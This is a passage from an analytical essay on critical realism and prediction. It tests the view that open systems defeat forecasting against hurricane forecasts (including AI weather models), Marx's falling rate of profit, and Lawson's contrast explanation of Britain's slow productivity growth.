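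Cangialosi and colleagues also compare the official forecasts with a rule of thumb. A simple statistical program called CLIPER5 projects a storm's path from its current motion and from the way earlier storms behaved, without any information about the present state of the atmosphere. They define a forecaster's skill as

s = 100 × (e₀ − e) / e₀

where e₀ is the average error of the rule of thumb and e is the average error of the forecaster. In 2025 the center's skill was 52% at twelve hours and 72% at two days. At two days, then, the official forecasts missed by only 28% as much as the rule of thumb did. Bhaskar was right that a rule of thumb may do better than a law, but here forecasters who combine laws with good measurements beat it easily.

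Sandy shows how far ahead forecasters can now predict an unusual event. Alan Thorpe, who directed ECMWF at the time, recalls in ECMWF's *Advancing Weather Science Through Collaboration* (2025) that the centre's forecasts gave a significant probability of a severe windstorm in the north-eastern United States nine and a half days before Sandy reached New Jersey, and two days before the storm formed. ECMWF runs its model many times from slightly different starting states, and nearly all the forecasts in this ensemble showed the storm's strange turn to the west. The American forecasts did not show it until much later. Both groups of forecasters knew the same laws of physics, so that knowledge can't explain why one group predicted the turn first.

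Something similar happened in October 2025 with Hurricane Melissa, the strongest storm ever to hit Jamaica. The air currents around it were weak, and the models disagreed widely about where it would go. Even so, the hurricane center's track forecast four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles (20 km), according to a presentation by NOAA, the center's parent agency. The main American physics-based model wrongly showed Melissa curving away before it reached Jamaica, as the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry wrote in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

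The strong claim is false of the weather, at least for a week or so ahead. People rightly evacuate coasts based on these forecasts. The weak claim survives, since nobody deduces the path of a hurricane with certainty, but it gives no reason to stop testing theories by forecasts. The hurricane center publishes probabilities that a storm will form within the next two days, and Cangialosi and colleagues found that in 2025 these generally matched how often storms did form. Its seven-day probabilities were less accurate, because storms formed more often than the lower ones implied.

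Small errors in the measured starting state grow until, after about two weeks, forecasts of the weather on a particular day are no longer useful. Forecasters can still predict a little about average conditions over longer periods. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report only a marginal improvement in ECMWF's forecasts for three and four weeks ahead. They also describe the skill of its seasonal forecasts that year as modest, and the centre's advisers noted that these had failed to predict a cold winter in North America.

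### What makes the weather favourable

Weather forecasters have several advantages that people who study societies mostly lack. The laws they use, which describe fluid motion and heat, have been well tested in other settings. They can measure the atmosphere's starting state. As with the falling leaf, they know how the influences combine, because forces add together and the resulting motion can be calculated from the total. They also find out within days whether they were right. The hurricane center issues a forecast for every active storm every six hours and later compares each one with the path the storm took. It issued 240 forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025, a fairly quiet season. Publishing a forecast also doesn't change a hurricane's course, whereas a prediction that a bank will fail may cause the failure if its customers read it.

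The laws were mostly known by the nineteenth century, so they can't account for the improvement since 1975. Much of it came from better knowledge of the starting state. In ECMWF's anniversary book, David Burridge, another former director, says that a new method of combining satellite and other observations, which the centre adopted in 1997, brought major improvements. Faster computers, finer grids and better ways of representing processes too small for the grid, such as the growth of individual clouds, also helped. Meteorologists of the 1970s already understood the main mechanisms quite well, but they lacked a detailed picture of the current weather and the means to calculate from it. Malthus made a similar point when he said that nobody can forecast population without knowing the condition in which people are living.

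Economists also have a lot of data, but a table of prices and wages describes an economy much less well than a modern weather map describes the atmosphere. Economists also lack a dependable rule for combining the influences on an economy, so the success of weather forecasting does not show that they could forecast as well.

### Forecasts by models that contain no equations of physics

Since 2025 some of the best hurricane forecasts have come from AI models that use none of these laws explicitly. Google DeepMind's model starts from ECMWF's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. It predicts the state a few hours later, then uses that prediction to make the next one, and so on for up to fifteen days. It learned to do this from nearly 20 terabytes of data on the global atmosphere and records of nearly 5,000 past storms, rather than being programmed with the equations of motion (Google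 DeepMind, *WeatherNext*, 2026). It can produce a fifteen-day forecast in less than a minute, and in 2026 forecasters began using it to generate 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm.

Cangialosi and colleagues report that in the 2025 Atlantic season this model's track forecasts were slightly better than the hurricane center's official ones from twelve hours to three days ahead. Its lead grew in 2026. Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that up to 6 September the model's track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific had been better than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the center's, and a method that blends several models and corrects their known biases did better than both.

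Alet, Andersson and colleagues (August 2026) described how the model works and how it had performed on past storms in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. Its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that had previously taken about a decade. Chalumeau and Renard (2026) found much the same in an independent study, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, which compared three learned models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The best of the three, a DeepMind model, forecast location better than the ensemble for 90% of the storms they evaluated in 2025.

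The model has also done well on individual storms. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). But its forecasts can jump from one run to the next. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, the model had the smallest average error, though James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

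These results support Bhaskar in one respect. The model predicted where Isaias would go but did not explain why, whereas a meteorologist can explain it by the air currents around the storm. *Comparison of AI and NWP Models in Operational Severe Weather Forecasting* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as one from deductive to inductive inference, that is, from calculating with laws to generalising from past cases. The farmer's rule of thumb also generalises from past cases, on a much smaller scale. Meteorologists had thought that good forecasts of a storm's strength required very fine detail, but the model works with a grid of 28 km, and Google DeepMind, which made it, calls the reason for its accuracy an open research question.

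Forecasters still need physics. Dan Brown of the hurricane center told AFP, in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), that physics-based models had built the baseline on which the AI models trained. To reconstruct the weather of 1950, for example, scientists run a physics-based model and adjust it to fit the surviving observations, which fills in the places where nobody was measuring. ECMWF estimates the starting state for each new forecast in a similar way. The learned models may also have picked up some physics. Chalumeau and Renard examined the relation between wind and pressure in the storms these models forecast, and their results suggest that the models capture physical relationships that hold well beyond ordinary weather. This evidence is indirect, because a model could reproduce such a relationship without representing the forces behind it.

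The results are harder to reconcile with the critical realist definition of an open system. A model that learns from past weather can forecast new weather only if some of the same statistical relations continue to hold. Fleetwood counts statistical regularities when defining open and closed systems, so by his definition the weather over the next five days is a closed system, even though Bhaskar chose weather to illustrate an open one. A critical realist could reply, in the spirit of Töttö, that the weather is nearly closed over a few days and becomes more open over a few months. That seems right, but nobody could have known in 1975 where the boundary lay, and meteorologists found out by making forecasts and checking them. If openness varies with the subject and the length of the forecast, and people discover how open a system is by trying to predict it, then openness is not a reason to avoid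 making predictions.

A critical realist can fairly add that the regularities last because the mechanisms that produce them last. The physical laws governing air and water are the same in 2026 as in 1940, so patterns in the old records are still a good guide. A forecaster who knows the mechanisms also has some idea which patterns will survive a change in conditions, such as a warmer ocean, and why. The learned model doesn't provide those reasons.

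Knowing how a model was trained can also show where it will fail. ECMWF's own AI model forecasts the tracks of hurricanes very well but badly underestimates their strength. Lowry traced much of the problem to the reconstructed weather data used to train it, which are too coarse to show the strongest winds and tend to weaken hurricanes too quickly. DeepMind avoided this by also training its model on the recorded strength of past storms. At ECMWF, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues used a second AI system to adjust the forecasts (*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, 2026). According to Local 10, this cut the error in strength to a third of its earlier size in tests on the storms of 2025.

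## Marx's falling rate of profit and the choice of which tendency to name

Karl Marx argued that the rate of profit in a capitalist economy tends to fall as firms use more machinery for each worker. Andrew Collier used critical realism to defend this law. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson replied that the same reasoning would support a law that profits tend to rise. The case is a problem for forecasting from tendencies, because productivity growth pushes the rate of profit both down and up.

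Reuten (2002) writes in *The Rate of Profit Cycle and the Opposition between Managerial and Finance Capital* that economists of Marx's time took it for granted that profits fall. William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that the statistics confirmed it and that only the cause was in question. Marx was therefore trying to explain what his contemporaries regarded as a fact, and his explanation could be tested against rival explanations even if nobody used it to make forecasts.

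### How mechanisation can lower or raise the profit rate

Marx (1894), in *Capital Vol. III*, defined the rate of profit as

r = s / (c + v)

where c is the value of machinery and materials ("machinery" from here on), v is wages, and s is the surplus, meaning the value that workers add beyond their wages. Marx measured value by the labour needed to produce things. Nothing in this dispute depends on accepting that measure, as Hodgson (2002), in *Some Claims Made for Critical Realism in Economics*, points out.

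Suppose machinery is worth 100 and workers add 100 of new value, half of which they receive as wages. The profit rate is 50/(100 + 50), or 33%. Firms with more machinery per worker produce more cheaply and can undercut their rivals, so competition pushes all firms to mechanise. If the same workers now operate twice as much machinery, they still add 100 of new value, but the profit rate falls to 50/(200 + 50), or 20%. In Marx's own series, wages and surplus stay at 100 each while machinery rises from 50 to 400, and the rate falls from 66⅔% to 20%.

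This calculation leaves out the rise in productivity that the machinery is meant to bring. If each machine now takes half as much labour to build, twice as many machines are again worth 100. If food and clothing also become cheaper, workers can buy the same goods with wages of 40, which leaves a surplus of 60. The profit rate is then 60/(100 + 40), or 43%, well above where it started.

| | Machinery | Wages | Surplus | Profit rate |
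|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50 | 50 | 33% |
| Twice the machinery | 200 | 50 | 50 | 20% |
| Cheaper wage goods, machines 30% cheaper | 140 | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Cheaper wage goods, machines 50% cheaper | 100 | 40 | 60 | 43% |

The profit rate ends up lower than it began if machines lose less than 30% of their value (the third row), and higher if they lose more. Someone who knows only that firms are mechanising therefore cannot tell whether the rate will rise or fall.

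A reply in MR Online to Carchedi and Roberts, two defenders of the law, makes the same point with a more extreme example. In this example, the ratio of machinery to wages starts at 25% and has to pass 3,025% before the profit rate begins to fall. Nothing in the theory shows that the ratio must climb that far rather than stop at, say, 2,400%.

Marx knew about these effects. Chapter 14 of *Capital Vol. III* lists six influences that hold the profit rate up:

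- longer or more intense work
- wages below their normal level
- cheaper machinery and materials
- a pool of unemployed people, whose cheap labour sustains industries that use little machinery
- foreign trade
- shareholders who accept low dividends

Marx called the law a tendency because "the same influences" that make the rate of profit fall also moderate the fall. In the previous chapter he had granted that the rate could rise if the surplus grew relative to wages and machinery became much cheaper. But he immediately added that in reality it "will fall in the long run", and said he had already shown this. He had shown only that the rate falls if the value of machinery grows fast enough, and he gave no reason why it must grow that fast.

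We should be careful about relying too much on that sentence. Friedrich Engels published the book after Marx's death, from a draft of 1864–65. Vollgraf and Jungnickel (2002), in *Marx in Marx's Words*, compared the two texts and reported that Engels left only a few sentences as Marx had written them. *Crisis and the rate of profit in Marx's Laboratory* traces a change in Marx's thinking, from a law about capitalism heading for breakdown to a theory of how capitalism works and may keep reproducing itself. Still, generations of readers, including some of the book's defenders, took the published version as a forecast.

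### Collier's defence and Hodgson's reply

Collier discussed the law in *Scientific Realism and Socialist Thought* (1989). According to Hodgson, Collier argued that many mechanisms operate in any actual situation, so scientists have to leave some out to formulate laws. He concluded that capitalism contains a mechanism that "necessarily generates a tendency of the rate of profit to fall". On this view, a decade of steady or rising profits does not refute Marx, because the mechanism may have been operating all along while others outweighed it.

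Hodgson accepts that scientists must leave things out, but asks why they should leave out some things rather than others. He argues that one could just as well focus on rising productivity in the industries that make machines, and leave out the growing quantity of machinery. Mechanisation then becomes the "counteracting factor", and the result is a law of the tendency of the rate of profit to rise. Hodgson calls this law and Marx's "equally phoney", and says that no defender of Marx has adequately answered the objection since he first made it in 1974.

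Collier might have replied that mechanisation comes first and that cheaper machines are only a consequence of it. But a consequence can outweigh the direct effect of its cause. For example, a shop that hires another salesperson pays the wages before making any extra sales, but the income from those sales may still exceed the wages.

Hodgson asks for too much when he says that Collier needs to show that the downward forces dominate the upward ones. A critical realist doesn't need to show this to claim that a downward tendency exists, any more than a physicist has to show that the standing man will fall over. The consistent position for a critical realist is that both tendencies exist, but anyone who takes it has to give up calling one of them *the* law and can no longer say which way the profit rate will go.

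Hodgson complains more broadly that critical realists have no method for judging which of several causes matters most, and he makes the same complaint about Lawson's work on British industry. He does not think this makes critical realism wrong. He concludes that Marx's law needs support from somewhere else, which seems right.

### Why a profit rate is not like a falling leaf

Hodgson expected critical realists to reply with the example of a falling leaf. Gravity pulls the leaf down even while the wind lifts it, and nobody thinks it arbitrary to speak of a law of gravity and treat the wind as interference. They would argue that the profit rate can be treated in the same way.

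He answers that gravity is more fundamental than wind because it always acts between any two masses, while wind requires an atmosphere. Physicists therefore had good reason to work out how bodies fall in a vacuum before adding the effects of air. Economists have no similar reason to start with mechanisation and add cheaper machines later.

This explains why physicists give gravity priority, but this kind of priority would not have helped Collier make a forecast. Gravity is as fundamental for a helium balloon as for a leaf, yet the balloon goes up. Likewise, even if mechanisation were the deeper cause, the rate of profit could still rise.

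More importantly, physicists can pump out the air and leave gravity acting alone, but nobody can separate mechanisation from productivity growth in this way, since firms buy machines to raise productivity. A better comparison is a larger aircraft engine, which adds both thrust and weight. An engineer would calculate whether the aircraft climbs faster with the new engine, rather than ask whether the thrust or the weight is the law.

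In 1961 the economist Nobuo Okishio assumed that firms adopt a new method only if it reduces their costs at current prices, and that wages continue to buy the same goods. He proved that, under these assumptions, the general rate of profit cannot be lower than it was before once prices have settled. This is a serious problem for the claim that mechanisation alone must lower the rate of profit. It does not show that the rate will not fall in practice, because wages may buy more over time, and prices may never settle before firms adopt the next new method.

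### Fleetwood's six meanings

Part of the trouble is that Marxist economists have used "tendency" to mean several things. In *The notion of tendency in Marx's 1894 Law of Profit* (1997), Geert Reuten asked whether Marx meant a force, which may be unobservable, or an observable result. In *Laws and Tendencies in Marxist Political Economy* (2011), Fleetwood drew on Reuten's work and distinguished six meanings. The table applies each meaning to the profit rate and shows what would count against the resulting claim.

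| Meaning of "tendency" | Claim about the profit rate | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | It falls over the decades | A long record with no decline |
| Cycle | It falls and recovers in waves | A record with no such waves |
| Statistical law | On average it falls when machinery grows relative to wages | No such link in the data |
| Counterfactual | It would fall if machinery grew relative to wages and nothing else changed | A case where nothing else changed and it did not fall |
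| Loose pattern | It often seems to fall | Very little, because the claim is so vague |
| Way of acting | Something in capitalism is pushing it down now | Nothing in the record of the profit rate alone |

Fleetwood accepts only the last meaning as genuine. He argues that the others all describe patterns in events, observed or merely possible, and that we already have words for those. An economist who says that profits "tend" to fall when mechanisation increases, and means that they fall on average, has described a statistical regularity, and the word "tendency" adds nothing. Fleetwood also puts the word into an equation. If r* = r + U/C is an exact relation between quantities, then "r* tends to equal r + U/C" has no clear meaning. Adding an error term gives it a meaning, but the statement then describes a statistical regularity again.

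Bhaskar uses "tendency" in the remaining sense, a thing's way of acting. Gravity pulls on a pen, for example, even while a hand holds it up. Similarly, Fleetwood says, the rate of profit could be tending to fall while every measurement showed it rising. In his view, the tendency belongs to a set of capitalist companies competing with one another.

Fleetwood is right that switching between these meanings can make a statistical claim look deeper than it is. But his preferred meaning depends more on the counterfactual one than he suggests. Physicists know how hard gravity pulls on the pen because they know what the pen would do if the hand let go. If we couldn't say anything about what would happen without the opposing causes, it would be hard to know what "pushing down" meant.

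Fleetwood's definition also doesn't settle the argument between Collier and Hodgson. He doesn't set out to settle it, since he uses the profit rate only as an example. Competing companies install more machinery, and they also make machinery cheaper. Both are ways of acting in Fleetwood's sense, so both tendencies are genuine.

### Whether anyone can test the tendency

Critics object that if a tendency can survive every contrary outcome, no evidence could count against it. Fleetwood comes close to inviting this objection when he writes that the absence of an event, or of a regularity, is no evidence that a tendency is absent. The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, whom Fleetwood quotes, worried that the whole debate over tendencies and regularities might be a quibble about the word "law".

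Bhaskar answered that scientists can test a tendency independently, in a closed system, and then assume that it is also at work elsewhere. This is a good answer for gravity, because bodies in a vacuum could have fallen at different rates but fell at the same rate.

Isolating a tendency by holding other factors fixed doesn't work well for the profit rate. No one can run an economy with the price of machines held fixed. We can hold it fixed on paper, but if surplus value (s) and variable capital (v) stay the same while constant capital (c) increases, the profit rate, s/(c + v), must fall. Because the calculation could not have come out any other way, it gives no support to Marx's claim that the rate tends to fall.

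The steps of the argument depend on facts that could have been otherwise: whether competition pushes firms to use more machinery per worker, how quickly machines get cheaper, and whether the surplus grows relative to wages. Economists can investigate each of these without knowing which way the profit rate has moved. They can also look for a case like Malthus's example of population growing after a plague, when a check on growth had weakened. If mechanisation pushes profits down and cheaper machines hold them up, profits should do worse in periods when machines stop getting cheaper while mechanisation continues.

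Such comparisons have to be between periods or whole economies rather than industries. Marx assumed that investors move their money to wherever profits are higher, which evens out profit rates across industries. So even if his theory was correct, an industry with a lot of machinery would earn about the same rate as one with very little.

Marx compared countries and expected the rate of profit to be lower in the more developed ones. But he added that the difference might vanish or reverse if workers in the less developed country were less productive, since they would spend more of the day producing the equivalent of their wages. This qualification is reasonable, and researchers can check it by measuring productivity. It becomes an excuse only if people raise it after a comparison contradicts Marx's expectation and don't measure productivity to see whether it applies.

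Fleetwood thinks that nobody can express a genuine tendency mathematically, so he proposes instead that researchers study companies from the inside, by observing them and interviewing workers and managers. He imagines a company where team working helps profits a little, but individual performance pay undermines the teams. A works council and a campaign against the unions then help a little, and new machinery upsets the balance again. The researcher concludes that, overall, this company has no tendency to make a profit.

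Research like this could show whether managers feel forced to mechanise, and why. But the researcher's conclusion depends on the relative strength of each influence, and Fleetwood says it is difficult to see how anyone could measure that. The same problem arises on a much larger scale with the general rate of profit, which no manager can observe.

### From "tends to fall" to "will fall in the long run"

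The causes that counteract a permanent cause need not be short-lived, as Bhaskar pointed out in *A Realist Theory of Science*. He was warning against the common assumption that a permanent cause must eventually prevail because whatever opposes it is temporary. The Sun's gravity, for example, has pulled on the Earth for about four and a half billion years, and throughout that time the Earth's sideways motion has kept it from falling into the Sun.

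Marx's best argument for a long-run fall in the profit rate is that the working day has a limit. He imagined one worker who replaces three and does as much surplus labour as two of them did. However hard the employer drives this worker, one person cannot do the work of three. In the earlier example, workers who add 100 of new value can never yield a surplus above 100, even if they work for nothing. The profit rate therefore cannot exceed 100/c, which is 25% if machinery is worth 400 and 10% if it is worth 1,000.

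This shows that the profit rate must eventually fall if the value of machinery per worker grows without limit. But a growing quantity of machinery doesn't guarantee a growing value. If the number of machines per worker doubles every twenty-five years while the labour needed to make each machine halves, the value of machinery per worker stays the same, and so does the ceiling on the profit rate. Neither process has to stop before the other, so a forecast requires knowing how fast machines per worker increase and how fast the labour per machine falls. Marx's theory doesn't specify either rate.

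Marx also wrote that the effects of the law become striking only in certain circumstances and after long periods. Unless the length of those periods is specified, no run of good profits could refute this forecast.

Right after defending the law as a tendency, Collier suggested that we may be able to forecast "with some degree of confidence that capitalism will collapse". Hodgson objects that Collier can't dismiss the evidence of actual profits as superficial and then make a forecast about actual events. Even if the profit rate were certain to fall, collapse wouldn't follow, because total profit can rise while the rate falls. In one of Marx's examples, the rate halves from 40% to 20% while total capital grows from 1,000,000 to 2,200,000, so total profit rises from 400,000 to 440,000.

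### What measured profit rates can show

Fleetwood quotes economists who have found a fall in the rate of profit. Tsaliki and Tsoulfidis wrote in 1994 that research confirmed a long-run decline in the advanced capitalist countries, beginning in the late 1960s or early 1970s. Fred Moseley concluded in 1991 that trends in the United States during the post-war expansion were largely consistent with Marx's hypothesis.

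These findings count against the view that profit rates never fall for long, but they are weaker evidence for a permanent downward trend. The decline that Tsaliki and Tsoulfidis describe began about a century after Marx drafted his argument and had lasted some twenty-five years when they wrote. We would also expect to see such a decline in the falling half of a long cycle.

Economists also can't identify the cause of a falling rate from the rate alone. In the original example, the profit rate is 33%. If machinery grows from 100 to 150 and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 50/200, or 25%. If machinery stays at 100 and wages rise from 50 to 60, the surplus shrinks to 40 and the rate falls to 40/160, also 25%. Marx had the first mechanism in mind, and he thought it absurd to explain the falling rate by rising wages, except in unusual cases. To tell the two apart, economists have to measure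 machinery and wages separately, and so would a forecaster who wanted to know whether the fall would continue.

Economists also have to decide what old machinery is worth. In the last row of the first table, machines have halved in value and the profit rate is 43%. But if the firms bought those machines for 200, before the price fell, their profit rate on what they actually spent is 60/(200 + 40), or 25%. One economist could therefore report that the profit rate had risen from 33% to 43%, and another that it had fallen to 25%, using the same company records. The gap narrows as firms replace old machines at the new price, but it does not close while machines keep getting cheaper.

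## Britain's slow productivity growth and Lawson's alternative to forecasting

Bhaskar wanted social scientists to judge their theories only by explanatory power, because they can't set up closed systems as physicists do in a laboratory. Researchers have since run many randomised trials, for example of job training schemes, so he overstated the point. But a trial measures only a scheme's average effect in one place, and nobody can randomly assign wage bargaining systems to countries.

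Lawson accepted Bhaskar's conclusion and tried to show how economists could find causes without relying on experiments or forecasts. His main example was Britain's slow growth in productivity, an economy's output per worker or per hour of work.

### Why Lawson expects economic regularities to break down

Bhaskar told Buch-Hansen of his intuition that most of the social world was "intrinsically open". His argument from laboratory experiments doesn't establish this, because it concerns the natural sciences.

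Lawson's reasons are more direct. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski summarise them in *How to Be Critical and Realist about Economics* before criticising his approach. Every market is in constant contact with other markets, so outside influences keep affecting it. People also think of new things to do. And much of what people can do depends on their relations with others (a teacher needs students), so economists can't study each person separately and add up the results. Regularities do appear where people have very little choice, as when drivers are stuck in a traffic jam.

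Econometricians use past data to estimate numerical relations, such as the one between wages and hours of work, and often forecast from them. Lawson objects that such a relation lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. He draws on a 1976 argument by the American economist Robert Lucas. Suppose unemployment has been low whenever inflation was high, because firms mistook a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products. If a government now raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, firms will come to expect it, and the old relation will disappear. Lucas wanted economists to model the decisions behind the relation, but Lawson drew the more drastic conclusion that this whole style of modelling is unsuited to society.

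The poor record of econometrics supports Lawson better than his definitions do. Morgan and Patomäki (2017), in *Contrast explanation in economics*, defend him partly by pointing out that econometricians have not agreed on which variables matter, cannot reproduce one another's coefficients and keep making bad forecasts. Syll (2023), in *Mainstream economics*, takes a similar view and concludes that economists can hope to establish at most "possible tendencies with varying degrees of generalizability".

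Lawson's definition of an open system makes his case look stronger than it is. Mohun and Veneziani (2010) point out in *Reorienting Economics?* that he calls a system open if the usual result fails to follow even once. By this standard, a relation that holds ninety-nine times in a hundred belongs to an open system, though any sensible economist would still use it. Fleetwood's definition avoids the problem by including statistical regularities, which allow for exceptions. Lawson also concedes that some economic relations hold closely enough for econometricians to use them, though only for a limited time and in a limited place.

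### Explaining a difference instead of a level

Lawson believes that rough, partial patterns survive in open systems, and that these demi-regularities are clues to the mechanisms at work. To follow them up he recommends contrast explanation, which means explaining why one thing happened rather than another that we had reason to expect. His simplest example is a field of crops. With some invented numbers, it goes like this:

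1. Notice a rough pattern. In most years the strips at one end of a wheat field yield about 10 tonnes a hectare, and the rest of the field yields about 8.
2. Ask about the difference. To explain why a strip yields 10 tonnes, we would have to account for the seed, the soil, the sunshine and much else. It is easier to explain why it yields 10 tonnes rather than 8.
3. Propose a mechanism. A river runs past the better end, so perhaps the roots there get more water. Lawson calls this step retroduction. Unlike the retrodiction of a storm's causes, it may involve proposing a mechanism that nobody has identified before.
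4. Test the mechanism on its other consequences. If water is the reason, the gap should widen in dry summers and nearly close in wet ones. If floods have left richer soil near the river, the gap should remain in wet summers too.

The comparison works because it removes whatever the strips have in common. If the common influences give every strip a yield of c, and the river adds w to the strips beside it, the difference is

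(c + w) − c = w

and nobody needs to know c. But this requires the common influences to be the same in both places and the river's effect simply to add to theirs. Lawson denies that social causes generally combine in this way, which makes it surprising that he expects the comparison to work so well in economics.

The fourth step also involves prediction. Anyone who accepts that water explains the gap should expect a wider gap in the next dry summer, even without knowing when that will be. Lawson's alternative to forecasting therefore still produces conditional forecasts of what will happen if something else does.

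Lawson's second example is "The Market for 'Lemons'", a 1970 paper in which the American economist George Akerlof asks why a nearly new car sells for so much less than a new one. Suppose half of all nearly new cars are good ones worth £10,000 and half are defective ones, or lemons, worth £4,000. Owners know which kind they have. Buyers can't tell, so they will pay at most about £7,000. Many owners of good cars then decide not to sell, which raises the share of lemons on the market and pushes the price down further. Morgan and Patomäki mention other possible causes of the price gap, such as the status that comes with a new car and the availability of credit.

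Kuorikoski and Ylikoski agree that good explanations account for contrasts, but say that mainstream economists already explain them. They also say that scientists should not wait to be surprised, since a biologist may learn more by asking why grass is usually green than by studying the rare cases when it isn't. They argue that to explain the price of used cars by what buyers don't know, we must be able to say what the price would be if buyers knew as much as sellers. That takes a model, in words or in equations. With such a model, we can predict that reliable inspections would narrow the gap between the two prices.

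Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's main objection is that contrast explanation doesn't show how to find the cause. Lawson relies on Mill's method of difference, which holds that if two cases are alike in every respect but one, that difference probably explains why they turned out differently. Farmers can find strips of land that are nearly alike, but an economist would be very lucky to find two used-car markets that differed only in what buyers knew. Lawson adds that the explanation that accounts for the most contrasts is the most likely to be true. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski reply that philosophers have not shown why explaining more should make a hypothesis more likely to be true, beyond the obvious point that more evidence is better.

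Their criticism seems correct, though limited. Lawson's four steps are a sensible way to organise an inquiry, but their reliability depends on how similar the cases being compared are, and countries differ from one another far more than strips of a field do.

### Why Britain grew more slowly than its neighbours

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per hour grew by about 3% a year in Britain between 1950 and 1973, compared with about 5% in France and 6% in West Germany. Britain's growth was still nearly double its rate between 1913 and 1950.

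The same growth figure can therefore look surprisingly high or low, and Lawson used this to show that the cause we find depends on the comparison we make. If we compare post-war Britain with its own past, we look for something that had improved, such as the growth of world trade, whereas if we compare it with other industrial countries, we look for something peculiar to Britain. In the "illustration" chapter of *Economics and Reality* (1997), Lawson made the second comparison, from the late nineteenth century to the 1980s, and concluded that the way British workplaces were organised partly explained the country's slow productivity growth.

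Lawson first argued in 1980, with Andrew Kilpatrick, that local bargaining had slowed Britain's productivity growth. British unions developed out of local organisations of craft workers, and workers continued to bargain with their own employers rather than mainly through national agreements. When a firm brought in new machinery without negotiating, its workers were well placed to resist, for instance by insisting that the new machine needed as many operators as the old one. The firm then gained less from the machine than a foreign competitor would, and had less reason to buy the next one. Kilpatrick and Lawson argued that, over the decades, this contributed substantially to Britain losing its lead in several manufacturing industries.

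Lawson called this explanation "broadly consistent with critical realism" because it refers to lasting social structures and explains how they last. He warned readers not to treat it as evidence for critical realism.

Hodgson finds the explanation plausible but objects that critical realism gives no reason to prefer it to rival explanations. Other scholars have blamed low investment, the distance between London's financiers and industry, rigid institutions, and poor management. Lawson rejected poor management as the cause, arguing that if British managers were less capable, firms that brought in managers from overseas should often have had notably better productivity. Hodgson answers that, by the same reasoning, workers from overseas should have been more accommodating, and British workers who emigrated should have kept resisting change. Both arguments assume that people behave the same way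 wherever they work.

A better version of the management explanation includes the institutions around the managers. Bernard Elbaum and William Lazonick argued in 1986 that British businessmen took the rigid institutions they had inherited from the nineteenth century as given, and failed to change them. They also described how lasting structures affected productivity, so their explanation fits critical realism as well as Lawson's does.

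Lawson relied on a 1983 comparison of several theories by G. Bernard Stafford, which in his words assigned localised bargaining "at least part of the responsibility". Hodgson replies that a partial cause need not be the main one. He adds that Stafford barely considered management and admitted that the evidence was "certainly not abundant". A 1980 statistical study by Richard Caves found that poor labour relations and poor management both reduced productivity in British industry. If so, the two explanations are compatible, and the remaining question is how much each cause contributed. The best evidence Hodgson cites on this is statistical, which is awkward for Lawson.

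Morgan and Patomäki defend Lawson by pointing out that economists who name different causes may be answering different questions. Someone who compares post-war Britain with pre-war Britain is asking a different question from someone who compares it with Germany. But this does not answer Hodgson, because bad management and localised bargaining are both meant to explain why Britain grew more slowly than other countries. A third proposed explanation for the same difference is that France and West Germany started well behind Britain in 1950 and could grow quickly by adopting methods already in use elsewhere.

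Unions also don't have the same effect everywhere. Morgan and Patomäki give the example of Sweden, where strong unions helped to speed up technical change in the post-war decades. Under the Rehn–Meidner model, named after two trade union economists, the unions sought similar pay for similar work across the country. This squeezed firms with low productivity, while the state retrained workers who lost their jobs and helped them move to new ones. Edwards (2006), in *Industrial Relations and Critical Realism*, reports similar differences in how unions responded to teamwork. Unions in Britain and the United States often saw it as a threat, while those in Germany and Sweden responded more favourably. Edwards thinks that Lawson's account isn't based firmly enough in critical realism, and that research on industrial relations could improve it.

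### What happened after the unions lost power

Lawson's chapter appeared in 1997, but he and Kilpatrick had published the explanation in 1980, just before British industrial relations changed greatly. Conservative governments passed several laws restricting strikes, and union membership fell from about 13 million in 1979 to about 8 million in the mid-1990s. We can therefore ask what someone who accepted the explanation in 1980 could have predicted.

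One would expect productivity to grow faster once workers were less able to resist new machinery. But bargaining also became more local in the 1980s, as many industry-wide agreements ended. If fragmented bargaining was itself the problem, productivity growth should have slowed. To forecast this, a reader in 1980 would have needed to know whether the strength of the unions or the fragmentation of bargaining was holding productivity growth back.

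The official figures show large productivity gains in manufacturing, but not exactly when those gains began. According to the Bank of England's *Growth in UK manufacturing between 1970–92*, output fell by 0.2% a year in that period while hours worked fell by 3.4% a year. Output per hour therefore rose by about 3.3% a year and roughly doubled. By the end, factories were producing slightly less than at the start, in fewer than half the hours.

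Economists disagree about the timing. They often look at total factor productivity, the part of output that they can't attribute to the amount of labour, machinery and other inputs. John Muellbauer estimated in 1991 that its trend growth in British manufacturing fell from about 3% a year in the 1960s to about 1% between 1973 and 1980, then rose to about 3½% in the 1980s. This is what we would expect if weaker unions helped. But Harris and Moffat (2020), in *The Decline of British Manufacturing, 1973–2012*, used data on individual plants and estimated that total factor productivity fell between 1973 and 1982, grew only marginally until 1994, and then grew strongly until 2012. If they are right, most of the improvement came long after the first union laws. That doesn't rule out a slow effect of those laws, but it leaves more time for other causes.

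Disney, Haskel and Heden found in *Restructuring and Productivity in UK Manufacturing* that half the growth in labour productivity between 1980 and 1992 came from plants opening, closing, and gaining or losing market share, rather than from improvements within plants that survived. For total factor productivity, the share was 80–90%. Much of this effect came from multi-plant companies closing their worst plants. Given Kilpatrick and Lawson's mechanism, we would look first for improvements inside existing plants, as resistance to new machinery weakened. However, weaker unions may also have made it easier to close plants, so the finding doesn't settle whether their explanation is right.

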